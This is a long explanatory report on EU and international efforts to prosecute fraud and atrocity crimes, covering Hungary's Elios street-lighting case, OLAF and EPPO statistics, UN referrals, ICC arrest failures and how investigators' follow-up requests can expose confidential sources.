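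Journalists had published much of the Elios story, so investigators did not need a confidential report to learn about it. Átlátszó, the investigative outlet that published *Újraindult a nyomozás az Elios-ügyben, amit Tiborcz István kétszer is megúszott* (2026), has covered the company since 2013. In 2015 another Hungarian outlet, Direkt36, sent dozens of public information requests and collected nearly a thousand documents about the company's projects. In the town of Keszthely, Elios had supplied lamps at 217,805 forints (about €695) each, whereas Budapest had bought its lamps directly from the manufacturer. Direkt36 calculated that the price differences had added tens of millions of forints to the cost of several projects, and hundreds of millions in at least one town.

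Government oversight offered little protection. According to Direkt36's *Company of Hungarian PM's Son-in-law Keeps Winning Public Projects Without Competition*, the Prime Minister's Office was responsible for monitoring these tenders in Hungary. Auditors of EU funds checked only a random selection of projects after the work had ended, and had not yet examined any of the street lighting projects.

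Opposition politicians went to the police, who opened an investigation in early 2015 and later added a complaint that drew on the journalists' findings. In 2016 the police closed the case and announced that nobody had committed a crime, as Direkt36's *Police closed investigation into the public tenders linked to Orban’s son-in-law* recounts.

OLAF began its own investigation that year. By January 2018 it had found "serious irregularities" and a "conflict of interest", according to OCCRP's *Hungary* (2018). It suspected that companies had colluded over the tenders and overcharged for the work. The journalism network VSquare counted 35 contracts in the case, worth about €40 million in total. OLAF recommended that Hungary recover €43.7 million and consider criminal proceedings.

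Prosecutors in Pest County, which surrounds Budapest, did order an investigation on suspicion of budget fraud. The police closed it in November 2018, again saying there had been no crime, and OLAF had no way to appeal.

Hungary dealt with the financial recommendation separately. According to Liberties, a network of civil liberties groups, the government decided not to submit the invoices to the European Commission and moved the cost to the national budget. Hungarian taxpayers therefore paid the whole bill, which RTL's *Újra nyomoznak az Elios-ügyben* (2026) puts at about 13 billion forints.

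The withdrawal solved the problem from the EU's point of view, because the EU budget no longer paid for the lamps. But it recovered nothing from the people who had allegedly defrauded the public. It also made the case harder to pursue from outside, since the Commission could hardly demand back money that Hungary was no longer claiming.

Residents had trouble finding out what OLAF had concluded, because it had sent its report only to the Hungarian authorities. A group in the town of Gyál, which considered the new lighting poor, sued for access, and the court ruled that the government had to release part of the report.

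### The case reopens

In April 2026 Orbán lost an election after 16 years in power, and Péter Magyar became prime minister. Within days of the vote, before the new government had taken office, prosecutors acted on two criminal cases that had barely progressed until then, according to Telex's *Prosecutor’s office suddenly eager to investigate suspicious cases in Hungary* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Hungary's Prosecutor General, Péter Fejes, announced that his office had ordered prosecutors to reopen the Elios case because the original investigation had been inadequate. According to Vajdaság MA's *Legfőbb ügyészség* (2026), another reason is that prosecutors want to examine why the government withdrew the projects from the final accounts of the EU programme after the police had closed the case. That withdrawal had settled the matter with the EU.

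Tiborcz denies wrongdoing and has called OLAF's recommendation politically motivated. *Tiborcz-reakció az Elios-nyomozás újraindítására* (Gazda, 2026) reports that Tiborcz's office took note of the decision and trusted that the investigation would settle every question for good.

Reopening the case doesn't prove that he or anyone else committed a crime. The new government has reasons to want the former leader's family in court, and the old one had reasons to keep them out. But the progress of the case has depended heavily on who governed Hungary. OLAF made its findings almost nine years ago, and no new OLAF report was needed to conclude that the police had not looked hard enough. Because of the delay, investigators now have to reconstruct tenders and conversations from as long ago as 2011.

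Prosecutors reopened a second case the same day. Hungary's National Roma Self-Government received mostly EU money to set up a network of job centres for disadvantaged people, but spent it on cars, furniture, unusable offices and a villa in Budapest. OLAF had looked into this programme too. In 2016 the responsible ministry admitted that there had been abuses and demanded the money back, but the government later assumed 1.3 billion forints of the debt, leaving the organisation to repay only 300 million. The tax authority closed its criminal investigation in 2022 after seven years, but prosecutors now cite new evidence.

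### Was Hungary's record good or bad?

While Orbán was in power, Hungarian prosecutors regularly defended themselves with OLAF's own figures. The Prosecution Service of Hungary's *Prosecution rate remains outstanding in cases involving judicial recommendations by OLAF* compares Hungary's indictment rate of 67% with an EU average of 39%. Prosecutors had made similar comparisons for years, including some that appear in Daily News Hungary's *Public Prosecutor’s Office* and *New OLAF report*.

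| Period (they overlap) | Hungary: indictments as a share of decisions | EU average |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 67% | 37% |
| 2017–2021 | 65% | 35% |
| 2019–2023 | 67% | 37% |
| 2020–2024 | 67% | 39% |
| 2021–2025 | 60% | 37% |

By contrast, the Financial Times' *How Hungary sidesteps Europe’s fraud watchdog*, published a month before the election, reports that OLAF recommended judicial proceedings in 52 Hungarian cases between 2015 and 2024, and that Hungary brought indictments in only 17.

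The two accounts are compatible. The prosecutors' 67% for 2020–2024 comes from only three decisions (two indictments and one dismissal) and leaves out 16 cases that were still open. As a share of all 19 recommendations, the two indictments come to 11%. The newspaper's 33% covers every recommendation, decided or not, over a period twice as long.

However, 33% is not obviously a bad result. The comparable share across the EU for 2021–2025 is 19%, although those cases have had less time to reach a decision. The Financial Times reports that OLAF made 509 judicial recommendations to the other member states over the same ten years, but not how many indictments followed, so its figures do not show that Hungary prosecuted less than they did. Hungarian prosecutors were also still acting on old recommendations. They filed 12 indictments in OLAF cases from 2020 to 2024, most of which must have come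 from recommendations made before 2020.

The better criticism of Hungary is about which cases it prosecuted. An indictment rate gives a case against a village contractor the same weight as one against a prime minister's son-in-law, so a prosecution service could charge most of the contractors, leave the politically connected alone and still beat the average. The Elios case fits this pattern, but establishing the pattern would require comparing all 52 cases.

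Hungary's record on recovering money looks worse. From 2015 to 2024 it returned €250.6 million of the €1.39 billion that OLAF recommended recovering, or 18%. The rest of the EU returned 71%. Hungary also accounted for 16% of all the money that OLAF flagged, while receiving about 2.9% of EU spending in an average year. OLAF told Hungarian customs to collect €285 million in evaded duties, of which it collected about €633,000, or 0.2%. OLAF cautioned that the figures were preliminary and could rise.

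Part of the explanation is that Hungary often did what it had done with Elios. XpatLoop's *What’s Behind Hungary’s Low EU Fund Repayment Rate?* (2026), citing the business site Portfolio, reports that the government usually withdrew disputed projects from EU financing, paid for them from the national budget and looked for other projects to spend the EU money on. The 18% may therefore make the EU's losses look larger than they were, but it probably doesn't exaggerate how rarely the companies involved had to pay anything back.

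The Commission has published a much higher recovery figure for the EU as a whole. According to Politis' *EU Plans New Strategy to Protect Budget From Fraud*, member states and EU institutions recovered more than 96% of the money OLAF had flagged in cases where monitoring finished between 2016 and 2025. OLAF's totals for the same ten years, €5.9 billion recovered out of €8.3 billion recommended, give about 71%. (This matches the Financial Times' figure by coincidence, as that figure leaves out Hungary and covers slightly different years.) As with the indictment rates, the higher figure leaves out unfinished cases, which are likely to include many of the difficult ones.

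### A prosecutor that governments do not control

The EPPO, which started work in 2021, can open a criminal investigation itself and bring the case to a national court, which removes the step at which the Elios case stopped. Telex's *What Hungary joining the EPPO will mean for investigating EU fraud* lists the EPPO's main areas of work, which include fraud of more than €10,000 involving EU funds and cross-border VAT fraud of more than €10 million.

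Most prosecutors at the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) are national prosecutors who stay in their own country, apply its criminal procedure and appear in its courts. But in EPPO cases they answer to the EPPO and may not take instructions from their government or their country's chief prosecutor. Panels of European prosecutors in Luxembourg decide whether to bring charges or drop a case, so a national police force that saw no crime could say so but could not close the case itself.

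When OLAF finds signs of a crime within the EPPO's remit, it now reports to the EPPO instead of making a judicial recommendation to the member state. This is a large part of why it made only 11 such recommendations in 2025. It sent 93 reports to the EPPO that year, and 59% of them led to an investigation. This figure can't be compared with the 37% indictment rate, since opening an investigation is a much earlier step than bringing charges. The EPPO has put its conviction rate over two years at close to 95% of cases that reach a verdict. This suggests that it brings strong cases, but it doesn't show how many weak or difficult ones it drops.

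The EPPO has no police force, so it still needs the state for nearly all the physical work. Its prosecutors can order national police, customs and tax investigators to search an office or trace a payment, and EU law requires states to ensure that those officials follow the order. This puts the EPPO in a much stronger position than OLAF, which can only ask for help. But a government can slow the EPPO down without disobeying it, by employing too few financial investigators or repeatedly assigning the good ones to other work. The EPPO had about 3,600 investigations open in 2025, so delays caused this way could be mistaken for an ordinary backlog.

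The EPPO also relies on national authorities to tell it about suspected fraud. A country that looks hard for fraud will report more of it, and so will seem more corrupt than one that doesn't. The European Court of Auditors has recommended that the Commission examine why reported fraud varies so much between countries and investigate the causes of any significant under-reporting.

National constitutions can also obstruct prosecutions. In Greece, only parliament can start criminal proceedings against ministers for what they did in office. In 2025 the EPPO therefore had to send parliament its evidence about two former agriculture ministers in an investigation into farm subsidies. The governing majority chose to hold a general inquiry instead of the procedure that could have led to charges.

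Until recently, a government could avoid the EPPO by not joining. Denmark and Ireland are outside it because they have long-standing opt-outs from EU justice policy. Hungary had no such opt-out, but Orbán's government stayed out, citing national sovereignty. As a result, the EPPO did not operate in Hungary, where OLAF flagged a disproportionate share of the money, and the politicians who kept it out were close to some of the people it might have investigated.

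Magyar's government applied to join the EPPO in May 2026. Wahl, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, reports that the Commission confirmed Hungary's participation on 10 July and that its decision took effect on 2 August. Hungary then had to nominate three candidates for European Prosecutor, from whom the other governments would choose one, and propose prosecutors to work inside the country. It also had to amend its laws on criminal procedure, the prosecution service and the police. Because Hungary joined, countries that join the EU in future will have to accept the EPPO as a condition of membership.

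The EPPO can prosecute only offences committed after 20 November 2017, and Elios's lighting projects ended in 2015, so the case remains with Hungary's own prosecutors.

### UN staff and experts

The UN has no equivalent of the EPPO. If OIOS concludes that a staff member has probably committed a crime, UN lawyers consider whether the allegation is credible enough to refer to a state. In a 2007 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report credible allegations to the suspect's country of nationality. The same procedure covers "experts on mission", who include UN police officers and military observers.

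The host state is often a more natural place for a trial, because the witnesses and evidence are there. Some host states do prosecute. In 2007 a federal jury in New York convicted Sanjaya Bahel, an Indian national who had headed a UN procurement section, of steering contracts to a friend's companies in return for discounted Manhattan property. OIOS investigators had built much of the case, and the UN waived his immunity.

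But many UN missions work in countries where the courts barely function or a foreign defendant could not expect a fair trial, so the Assembly turned to the suspect's home country. Even with excellent courts, some states, particularly those with a common-law tradition, can prosecute their citizens for only a few kinds of crime committed abroad. A group of legal experts proposed a treaty in 2006 to close this gap, but states have not adopted it. The Assembly has since urged them to change their own laws, with uneven results.

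Even a willing prosecutor then has trouble gathering evidence. Suppose a UN logistics officer from one country takes bribes in a second country from a fuel supplier in a third. The prosecutor in the officer's home country has an OIOS report, but a criminal court may not accept it as proof. To get evidence the court will accept, the prosecutor needs help from two foreign governments, one of which may be fighting a civil war.

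A referral does not oblige the home country to investigate. The Secretary-General asks states what they have done with the cases, and reports the referrals and answers to the Assembly every year. Many referrals have received no substantive answer. The UN has little to bargain with, because it has usually dismissed the person already.

### Soldiers in peacekeeping contingents

Soldiers in a national contingent fall under a stricter rule. When the UN sends a peacekeeping mission to a country, it signs an agreement with the government there, usually based on a model from 1990. Under that model, only the soldiers' own country can try them for crimes, so the host state cannot try them even for murdering or raping its own citizens on its territory. The UN cannot waive this protection, because it belongs to the state that sent the troops.

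The UN accepts this because it has no army and borrows soldiers from governments. Few governments would lend troops if a foreign court could try them. Contingents also remain under their own country's military law, which their commanders use to keep discipline.

The contributing state also gets the first chance to investigate. Under the UN's standard agreement with these states, revised in 2007, the UN notifies the government of an allegation and gives it ten working days to say whether it will investigate. If the government does not reply in time, the UN can carry out an administrative investigation, usually through OIOS, but it then has to give the government the findings.

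A state may well want to punish a soldier who has embarrassed it, and courts martial do convict peacekeepers. But the state has less reason to establish that its officers knew about the abuse, or that it sent badly trained troops. If it holds the trial at home, thousands of kilometres away, the victims may never learn the outcome.

The UN has some leverage over these states, since it pays them for their troops and many value the income and prestige. In 2016 the Security Council asked the Secretary-General to replace all of a country's units in a mission if that country failed to investigate allegations of sexual abuse, hold the perpetrators accountable or report back. But missions are often short of soldiers, which makes it hard for the UN to send units home. In September 2021 it did send home Gabon's entire contingent of about 450 from the Central African Republic after allegations of sexual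 abuse. Gabon announced its own investigation, and it was up to Gabon whether to put anyone on trial.

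## Arresting suspects

The ICC can bring a case to trial without a national prosecutor, but it cannot try people in their absence, so it needs states to arrest them. A former prisoner can give the prosecutor a full account of torture in a prison and still never see a trial if no government will arrest the man who ran it.

### How a warrant becomes an arrest

The prosecutor applies to a panel of judges for a warrant. The judges issue one if they find reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime the Court can try, and if arrest seems necessary, for example to keep the suspect away from witnesses.

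The Court may keep an arrest warrant sealed and tell only the governments it asks for help. A suspect who is unaware of the warrant may keep travelling, which gives police abroad a chance to arrest him. Publishing the warrant gives up this advantage, but it makes hosting the suspect more embarrassing and encourages journalists to report where he goes.

The Court's registry then sends a request to any state where the suspect might be, through the channel that state has chosen. In urgent cases it can ask for a provisional arrest and send the full paperwork later. If the paperwork does not arrive within 60 days, the state may release the suspect.

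After the arrest, a national court checks that the police have the right person, followed the proper process and respected the suspect's rights. It cannot review whether the ICC should have issued the warrant. The government then hands the suspect over. Arresting and handing over a suspect therefore requires the police, a court and usually at least one ministry, and any of them can stop the process.

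In *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations*, the Court's president, Akane (2026), counted 32 public warrants still outstanding when the last reporting year ended in the summer of 2026. Any sealed warrants would add to that number. The Court holds far fewer people than it is looking for. Those in its custody during 2026 included Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, and Khaled El Hishri, a Libyan, who were both awaiting trial. It also held two people it has convicted, Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a former militia commander in Darfur, and Mahamat Said Abdel Kani, from the Central African Republic.

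### Italy releases Osama Elmasry Njeem

Njeem was a senior figure in Al-Radaa, the armed group that runs Mitiga Prison in Tripoli. The prosecutor applied for a sealed warrant against him on 2 October 2024 and did not mark the application as urgent, according to the ICC's *Decision on Italy's non-compliance with a request for cooperation* (2025). The judges were still considering it on 17 January 2025, when the prosecutor's office learned that Njeem was in Europe's passport-free Schengen area. The judges issued the warrant the next day, by a majority. The registry did not know exactly where he was, so it asked six European states to arrest him. The judges also ordered the registry to ask for any phones or other evidence he was carrying to be seized.

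Police in Turin arrested Njeem on 19 January. Over the next two days the registry repeatedly asked Italy's justice ministry when a court would hear the case, and suggested formal consultations in case there was a problem. The ministry did not give it a date. On 21 January, after the Court of Appeal in Rome had ordered Njeem's release, Italy flew him back to Libya on a government plane. The justice ministry told the ICC about the release on 27 January.

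Italy later defended itself mainly by citing its own law. The Rome court had held that the police could not make such an arrest on their own initiative. The ICC prosecutor replied that the Italian statute did not address this point, and that the justice minister could have fixed any defect by sending the papers to the general prosecutor in Rome. The ICC judges did not need to settle the dispute, because the Rome Statute requires each member to have procedures that work.

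Italy also argued that the ICC should have sent the warrant directly to the justice minister. The judges pointed out that Italy had designated its embassy in The Hague to receive such requests, and that the ministry had the warrant well before the hearing. Italy's third argument was that Libya had asked for Njeem's extradition at the same time. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the prosecutor later noted that Italy's own documents showed this request had reached the ministry only on 22 January, when Njeem was already free.

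No court order explains why the ministry stopped answering the ICC, or why the government was in such a hurry to fly Njeem home. A government should obey its courts, though, and the release order may have been a sincere reading of a badly drafted law. The ICC referred Italy to the Assembly of States Parties in January 2026, three months after the finding against it. The referral also covers Italy's failure to search Njeem and seize his belongings, none of which reached the Court.

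### What his return meant for witnesses

This arrest may have been worse for the people who had helped the prosecutor than no arrest. While the warrant was secret, Njeem had less reason to look for whoever had spoken to the Court. After his arrest in Turin, he knew about the case, and he was back in the city where many of the witnesses lived. The judges published the warrant on 24 January, three days after he flew home.

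Victims in Tripoli told Lawyers for Justice in Libya, a Libyan human rights organisation, that they feared reprisals because Njeem now knew they had given the prosecutor critical information. The organisation reported this to ICC member states in its *LFJL Statement on Non-Cooperation at the 24th Assembly of State Parties* (2025). The statement does not describe any actual reprisal, but fear alone is enough to keep future witnesses quiet, and Italy's government bore none of these consequences.

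In November 2025 Libya's attorney general announced that Njeem was in detention, after ten complaints of torture, one involving a death. The attorney general intends to try him in Libya. Libya Crimes Watch, another human rights group, doubts that this will lead to a meaningful trial, since Libyan law does not cover war crimes or crimes against humanity and militias can pressure the courts.

### Germany surrenders Khaled El Hishri

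The ICC also wanted El Hishri over alleged crimes at Mitiga Prison. Germany arrested him on 16 July 2025, six days after the judges issued a sealed warrant, and surrendered him on 1 December. In July 2026 the judges confirmed all the charges. They have set his trial for 4 May 2027. It will be the first from the Libya investigation, 16 years after the Security Council referred the situation to the Court.

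Ali Omar, the director of Libya Crimes Watch, explains the difference between the two cases in the Coalition for the ICC's *The ICC, Non-Cooperation and the Cost of Impunity in Libya*. Njeem had more influence than El Hishri. Libya's government, its embassy in Rome and its attorney general all intervened on his behalf, and armed groups in Tripoli made threats. Italy wanted Libya's help in controlling migration, and it had business interests and citizens there to protect. El Hishri had no comparable backing, and Germany had little at stake in Libya. By the time El Hishri was arrested, the death of a powerful militia leader had also weakened the armed groups that might have objected.

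This is plausible, but Omar is a campaigner, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of politics from that of other differences between them. Njeem had evaded arrest in Germany shortly before he reached Turin, quite possibly because the judges had only just issued the warrant. The Italian police arrested him within a day of the request, and cooperation broke down only once the case reached the courts and ministries in Rome.

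### Putin, Netanyahu and the immunity argument

A government can face much worse consequences for arresting another country's leader than for arresting a prison commander. The ICC has sought Vladimir Putin's arrest since March 2023 over the alleged unlawful deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, which buys most of its fuel from Russia, received him in September 2024. Tajikistan, a Russian ally, received him in October 2025 after telling the Court that it would not arrest him. The judges found that both states had broken their obligations.

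The Court asked Hungary on 21 March 2025 to arrest Benjamin Netanyahu and invited it to consultations, but Hungary neither responded nor requested any, Daily News Hungary reports. Netanyahu arrived on 3 April, and Hungary began withdrawing from the Court the same day.

Mongolia and Tajikistan both cited immunity as grounds for not arresting Russia's president. States normally may not arrest each other's serving presidents. Article 27 of the Rome Statute removes this immunity before the Court, but Russia never joined the Statute, so its president may still have it. Article 98 also bars the Court from asking a state to violate a third country's immunity unless that country waives it.

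The judges answer that immunity protects a leader from other states, not from an international court. Police who carry out an ICC warrant act for the Court, so Russia has no immunity to waive. In a 2019 case about Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, the appeal judges added that customary law had never recognised such immunity before international courts. On this view, the Statute's members did not take away any immunity that states outside it had.

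Critics think the ICC's members gave it a power that none of them had individually. If the critics are right, a state that arrests Putin meets its obligation to the Court but violates Russia's rights. Governments are inconsistent about this. The Moscow Times' *Did the International Criminal Court Just Ease Restrictions on Putin?* (2026), an opinion article, notes that many governments insisted on immunity for serving leaders when they designed a special tribunal for Russia's aggression against Ukraine. Members have to follow the ICC's settled case law, but their doubts make it easier for them to sympathise with a government that doesn't.

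The warrants still restrict where both men can go. Putin stayed away from a summit in South Africa in 2023, and according to the same article, Hungary is the only member state Netanyahu has visited. Counting failed arrests leaves out the trips that suspects decided not to make.

### The June 2026 decision on consultations

In 2026 a member state that was considering hosting peace talks that Putin might attend consulted the Court under Article 97, which covers problems with carrying out a request. The judges have kept the state's name confidential. The opinion article's guess is Switzerland, whose foreign minister had talked publicly in August 2025 about giving Putin immunity for such a visit.

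The judges ruled on 9 June that a state may consult the Court only about a concrete difficulty with a specific request, according to *Can Peace Negotiations Justify Non-Execution of ICC Arrest Warrants?* (Maia, 2026). The state cannot use consultations to get general legal advice or permission to disobey, and its duty to arrest continues while it consults. Only the Security Council can suspend that duty.

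The judges then made a concession for peace conferences that the UN formally convenes in a member state. If a wanted leader attends in an official capacity and the state does not arrest him, the judges may take its obligations under the UN Charter into account when they decide whether it broke the Statute. Talks that a government organises without the UN do not qualify.

Maia stresses that this does not create an exception to the duty to arrest, since the Court still decides afterwards whether the state complied. In practice, though, governments now know of one situation in which they have a reasonable chance of avoiding a finding of non-compliance. That is probably acceptable, because a government that expects the Court to listen has a reason to consult it beforehand, which Italy and Hungary did not do.

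### Does a state arrest only suspects who no longer matter?

On 11 March 2025 police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport, and the government put him on a plane to The Hague that night. The ICC has charged him with crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs. Its judges confirmed the charges in April 2026 and set the trial to open on 30 November.

The Philippines had left the ICC in 2019, although the judges held that they could still try crimes committed while it was a member. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. had said for years that he would not help the court. He had won office in an alliance with the Duterte family, but the alliance had collapsed by 2025. The lower house had impeached Duterte's daughter Sara, the vice president, five weeks before the arrest, which came two months before midterm elections.

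No Philippine court held a hearing before Duterte's plane left, and one of his lawyers called the transfer a kidnapping. The Philippines, which is outside the Court, skipped a procedural step to surrender a suspect, while a founding member cited a procedural defect as a reason for releasing one. Procedure was probably not the main reason for either government's decision.

A common explanation is that states arrest people once they stop mattering to those in power. This fits El Hishri, as well as Putin and Netanyahu, who matter a great deal and have not been arrested. It fits Duterte less well, because he still had a large following and Marcos had reason to want him gone. In 2011, Côte d'Ivoire's new president also surrendered a rival, Laurent Gbagbo, whom he had defeated and whom the ICC later acquitted.

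Bashir is a clear counterexample. Sudan's army overthrew and imprisoned him in 2019, so he could no longer protect anyone, but Sudan has never surrendered him. Some of the generals who replaced him had served in Darfur under his rule, and they may not have wanted him or his associates to testify in The Hague.

The evidence fits better if governments surrender suspects when doing so does them little political harm or removes an opponent. But this explanation is also easier to defend after the fact, because almost any refusal can be said to avoid some political harm. It would be more convincing if it predicted which suspects governments would surrender. In May 2026 the judges unsealed a warrant for Ronald dela Rosa, a senator and ally of the Duterte family who had been Duterte's police chief. Marcos would seem to have the same reasons to surrender him as he had to surrender Duterte. Six months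 later, Akane reported the unsealing but no surrender. A delay is not a refusal, but this one suggests that governments don't automatically arrest suspects when it is in their political interest.

### What the Assembly has done

The president of the Assembly of States Parties, Päivi Kaukoranta, tries to intervene before a suspect arrives. The Assembly's *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025) describes letters that Kaukoranta sent to Hungary three days before Netanyahu's visit and to Tajikistan the day before Putin's. Neither government changed its mind, and Kaukoranta published each letter only after the visit had begun.

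Hungary's representative appeared before the Bureau in September 2025, after the referral. He repeated the arguments his government had made to the judges and said that Hungary was leaving the Court. The Bureau took note of this. Tajikistan, like Italy, received an invitation in 2026, to the Bureau's meeting on 6 May, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators.

Human Rights Watch's *International Criminal Court Justice at Risk* (2025) points out that in December 2025 the Assembly held a full session on non-cooperation for the first time in 24 years. The organisers focused the session on preventing failures through Article 97 consultations. The resolution the Bureau had proposed beforehand "takes note" of the finding against Hungary, as the Assembly had done with the finding against Mongolia a year earlier. It urges states to consult the Court in good faith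 but does not criticise Hungary.

Omar wants states to impose travel bans and asset freezes on officials who obstruct arrests. Governments could do this individually, without amending the Statute. The main argument against harsher measures is that they may prompt members to leave. Six states gave notice of withdrawal during the last reporting year, and another has since taken steps to do so. Withdrawal takes a year and does not cancel a state's existing duties, but a government that expects penalties may leave before it is next asked to arrest someone. But Hungary tried to leave when the most it faced was a meeting, so mild treatment doesn't guarantee that members will stay.

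The Assembly's 2026 session in The Hague is its first regular session since the judges referred Italy and Tajikistan. It had adopted no resolution on either country by 5 December. The Trust Fund for Victims' *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026) lists draft resolutions for 6 December and their adoption for 7 December, the closing day.

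## How following up a report can reveal its source

When Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, he learned that the ICC had a case against him, and witnesses in Tripoli had to worry that he would work out who had talked. A suspect or a government can often start to identify a source much earlier, because investigators following up a confidential report have to ask for something, go somewhere or meet someone, and what they choose depends on what the source told them.

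Following up a report can put its source in danger even if nobody names the source. Officials who want to find the source can start with everyone who could have supplied a given piece of information and rule people out. Clues can come from the wording of a request for help, the site or document the investigators choose to examine, surveillance of the investigators and the people they meet, the case file that national authorities receive, or the evidence the accused sees at trial.

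### The wording of a request

In an invented example, a state laboratory has had a serious accident, which the government is hiding. Sixty people know about the accident. Twelve of them also know that a technician recorded it in a particular maintenance log. Three of those twelve missed a meeting at which the director told the other nine to replace the log, and they have not heard about that instruction since. One of the sixty contacts an international body, which writes to the government.

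If the investigators ask for information about any accidents at the laboratory that year, any of the sixty people could be the source. If they ask for the maintenance log, only twelve of them could be. If they also ask why the director wanted to replace it, officials can rule out the three people who missed the meeting, which leaves nine.

Officials can also learn from what the investigators leave out. If the investigators ask for the log but seem unaware of the director's order, the three people who missed the meeting become the obvious suspects. This inference is weaker, because the investigators may have kept quiet about the meeting on purpose, but it is enough for a government willing to interrogate three people on a guess.

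Asking for more files can widen the pool of suspects again. Suppose the investigators ask for twenty files, including the log, and do not mention the meeting. Twelve people know about each file, and each of the sixty employees knows about at least one. If officials cannot tell which file the source reported on, they face 240 combinations of file and person. The average employee knows about four files and so appears in 4 of the 240 combinations, which returns the chance that this employee is the source to 1 in 60.

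| What the investigators ask about | People who fit | Chance that a given one is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Any accident that year | 60 | 1.7% |
| The maintenance log | 12 | 8.3% |
| The log and the director's order | 9 | 11.1% |
| The log, apparently unaware of the order | Probably 3 | Up to 33.3% |
| Twenty files, including the log | 60 | 1.7% on average |

The longer list protects some sources more than others. A deputy director who knows about all twenty files appears in 20 of the 240 combinations, or 1 in 12, which is no better than when the investigators asked for the log alone. Extra files protect a source by moving suspicion onto colleagues who know about other files, so they can't help a source who knows about everything on the list. In a country where the police beat suspects, protecting a source this way may also get those colleagues beaten.

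In practice, officials would first suspect whoever had complained about the log internally or argued with the director, rather than treating everyone as equally likely to be the source. The investigators also need a plausible reason to request the other nineteen files, because officials will recognize irrelevant ones, such as canteen invoices, as padding. A second request can also reveal the investigators' interest in the log if it lists the log with nineteen new files, because the log will be the only file on both lists.

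Anonymous reports make it harder for investigators to protect the source when they follow up. The investigating body cannot leak a name it was never given, but investigators who don't know who the source is also cannot tell which details would identify that person. For example, investigators in The Hague might reveal a date that seems harmless, without knowing that only two people were in the building that day.

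The law also pushes investigators to be precise. The ICC prosecutor must describe what a state should look for in as much detail as possible, and Kenya objected to the request for Uhuru Kenyatta's records as too broad. OLAF must justify in writing why it needs bank data. These rules protect people from speculative searches, but they also give an unwilling government an excuse to reject a request that is vague enough to hide a source.

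Article 87 of the Rome Statute deals with part of this problem. It requires states to keep requests confidential, and Article 87(4) lets the Court, when it asks for help, take any measures necessary for the safety and well-being of victims, potential witnesses and their families, including measures to protect information. The Court can therefore leave a witness's name out of a request and ask the state to handle any information shared in a way that protects these people. Article 54 allows the prosecutor to take steps to protect any person, which would cover a source who will never testify.

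These rules work well when the state wants to protect the witness. If a militia is looking for the witness, a justice ministry can restrict the request to two trusted officials and keep it out of the local police station. The rules work much less well when the threat comes from the ministry itself, because its officials have to read the request to carry it out. The Court can ask them to handle it carefully but has no way to check what they tell their colleagues.

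### The choice of site or document

Investigators can also reveal what they know by where they look. In the tender case, OLAF's inspectors might start their visit to the training company by asking for the folder that holds both the agency's draft and the company's corrections. If only three employees can open that folder, a manager watching the inspectors will have only three people to suspect. Officials from the host state may be watching too, since they can take part in an on-the-spot check.

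OLAF's forensic staff often copy a whole drive and search it later so that the company doesn't see which folder interested them, much as inspectors might ask for twenty files to hide their interest in one. Inspectors can also interview everyone in the department, including the source, and ask them the same questions. Leaving out the source to spare them stress would be a mistake, because colleagues may notice who wasn't called in. But copying and interviewing this widely takes time, and data protection rules limit how much irrelevant material OLAF may take.

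An interview can also reveal a source. Under the consolidated text of OLAF's regulation, published by the European Union (2021), OLAF must draw up a record of each interview and let the person approve it or add comments. If OLAF begins to suspect a witness, it must stop the interview and tell the witness their rights as a suspect. These rules are fair to the witness, but the record shows who told OLAF what, and OLAF may later attach it to its report.

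### The surveillance of OLAF's investigators in Hungary

A government that cannot identify a source from a request can follow the investigators and see whom they meet. Hungary's foreign intelligence agency, the Information Office, allegedly did this while OLAF was investigating the street lighting company Elios. Panyi and Pethő (2024) make this allegation in *Hungary’s spying on EU officials sparked intelligence infighting*. They work for the investigative outlet that had collected documents about the company's tenders.

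OLAF sent investigators to Hungary four times, on 7–9 October 2015, 23–28 May 2016, 9–13 January 2017 and 26–29 March 2017. The investigators were Hungarian nationals, and an Italian inspector joined them on the second visit. According to the journalists' sources, the intelligence agency tapped phone calls in which the investigators discussed Elios at length, followed them through the country, and secretly recorded their official and private meetings. A former intelligence officer said that the agency watched nearly every EU delegation that came to Hungary.

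The investigators apparently noticed that they were being followed. Their movements sometimes made this obvious, and word of it got back to the agency. One intelligence officer learned about the operation only because the investigators had spotted the surveillance teams. Hungarian officials also asked visitors from the EU what kind of phone they used. One visitor with an old phone that could only make calls and send texts had to explain repeatedly why they didn't have a smartphone.

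At the time, the agency answered to János Lázár, the minister who ran the Prime Minister's Office. Lázár had been mayor of Hódmezővásárhely, the town that gave Elios its first big lighting contract, and the company used that contract as a reference to win others. If the allegation is true, a minister with a possible personal interest in the investigation could have learned what OLAF knew while it was still gathering evidence.

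The journalists' evidence is testimony from unnamed sources, mostly current or former intelligence officers and government politicians. Several described the surveillance independently, and several EU officials confirmed that reports of it had reached Brussels. No document has emerged. The sources say this is because the agency gave politicians the results of sensitive operations on plain white paper, outside the filing system. In the summer of 2018, after Lázár had left the government, a team of about thirty people from other security bodies spent weeks in the agency's headquarters searching for records of such operations and found very little.

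The team may have found so little because no records were kept, or because insiders had exaggerated their story. Some of the sources had taken sides in a power struggle within the government and may have wanted to damage a rival. But officers who describe their own agency's illegal operations take a considerable risk.

The ministries and agencies involved did not answer the journalists' questions. After publication, the government said it did "not deal with fake news reports" (Boros, 2024, *Hungarian intelligence agency spied on EU officials*). The article also mentions claims that agents searched hotel rooms and hacked laptops, but the government did not address any of the details. OLAF would not comment either, citing its duty to keep investigations confidential.

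Two later developments make the allegation more credible without confirming it. According to Telex's *Hungarian spy ring targeted EU officials, Commission probe concludes* (2026), an internal European Commission inquiry concluded that Hungary had placed intelligence officers in its diplomatic mission in Brussels between 2013 and 2016, and that they had tried to get information from Hungarian nationals working for the Commission. The inquiry could not establish whether anyone besides the officers was responsible. On 4 December 2026 Péter Magyar, the new prime minister, announced that the intelligence service had given parliament an interim report on how the service was used politically under Viktor Orbán. B.T.'s *Magyar* (2026) describes the report as concerning unjustified surveillance of government critics and the opposition. As the press describes them, neither the inquiry nor the interim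 report covers OLAF's visits.

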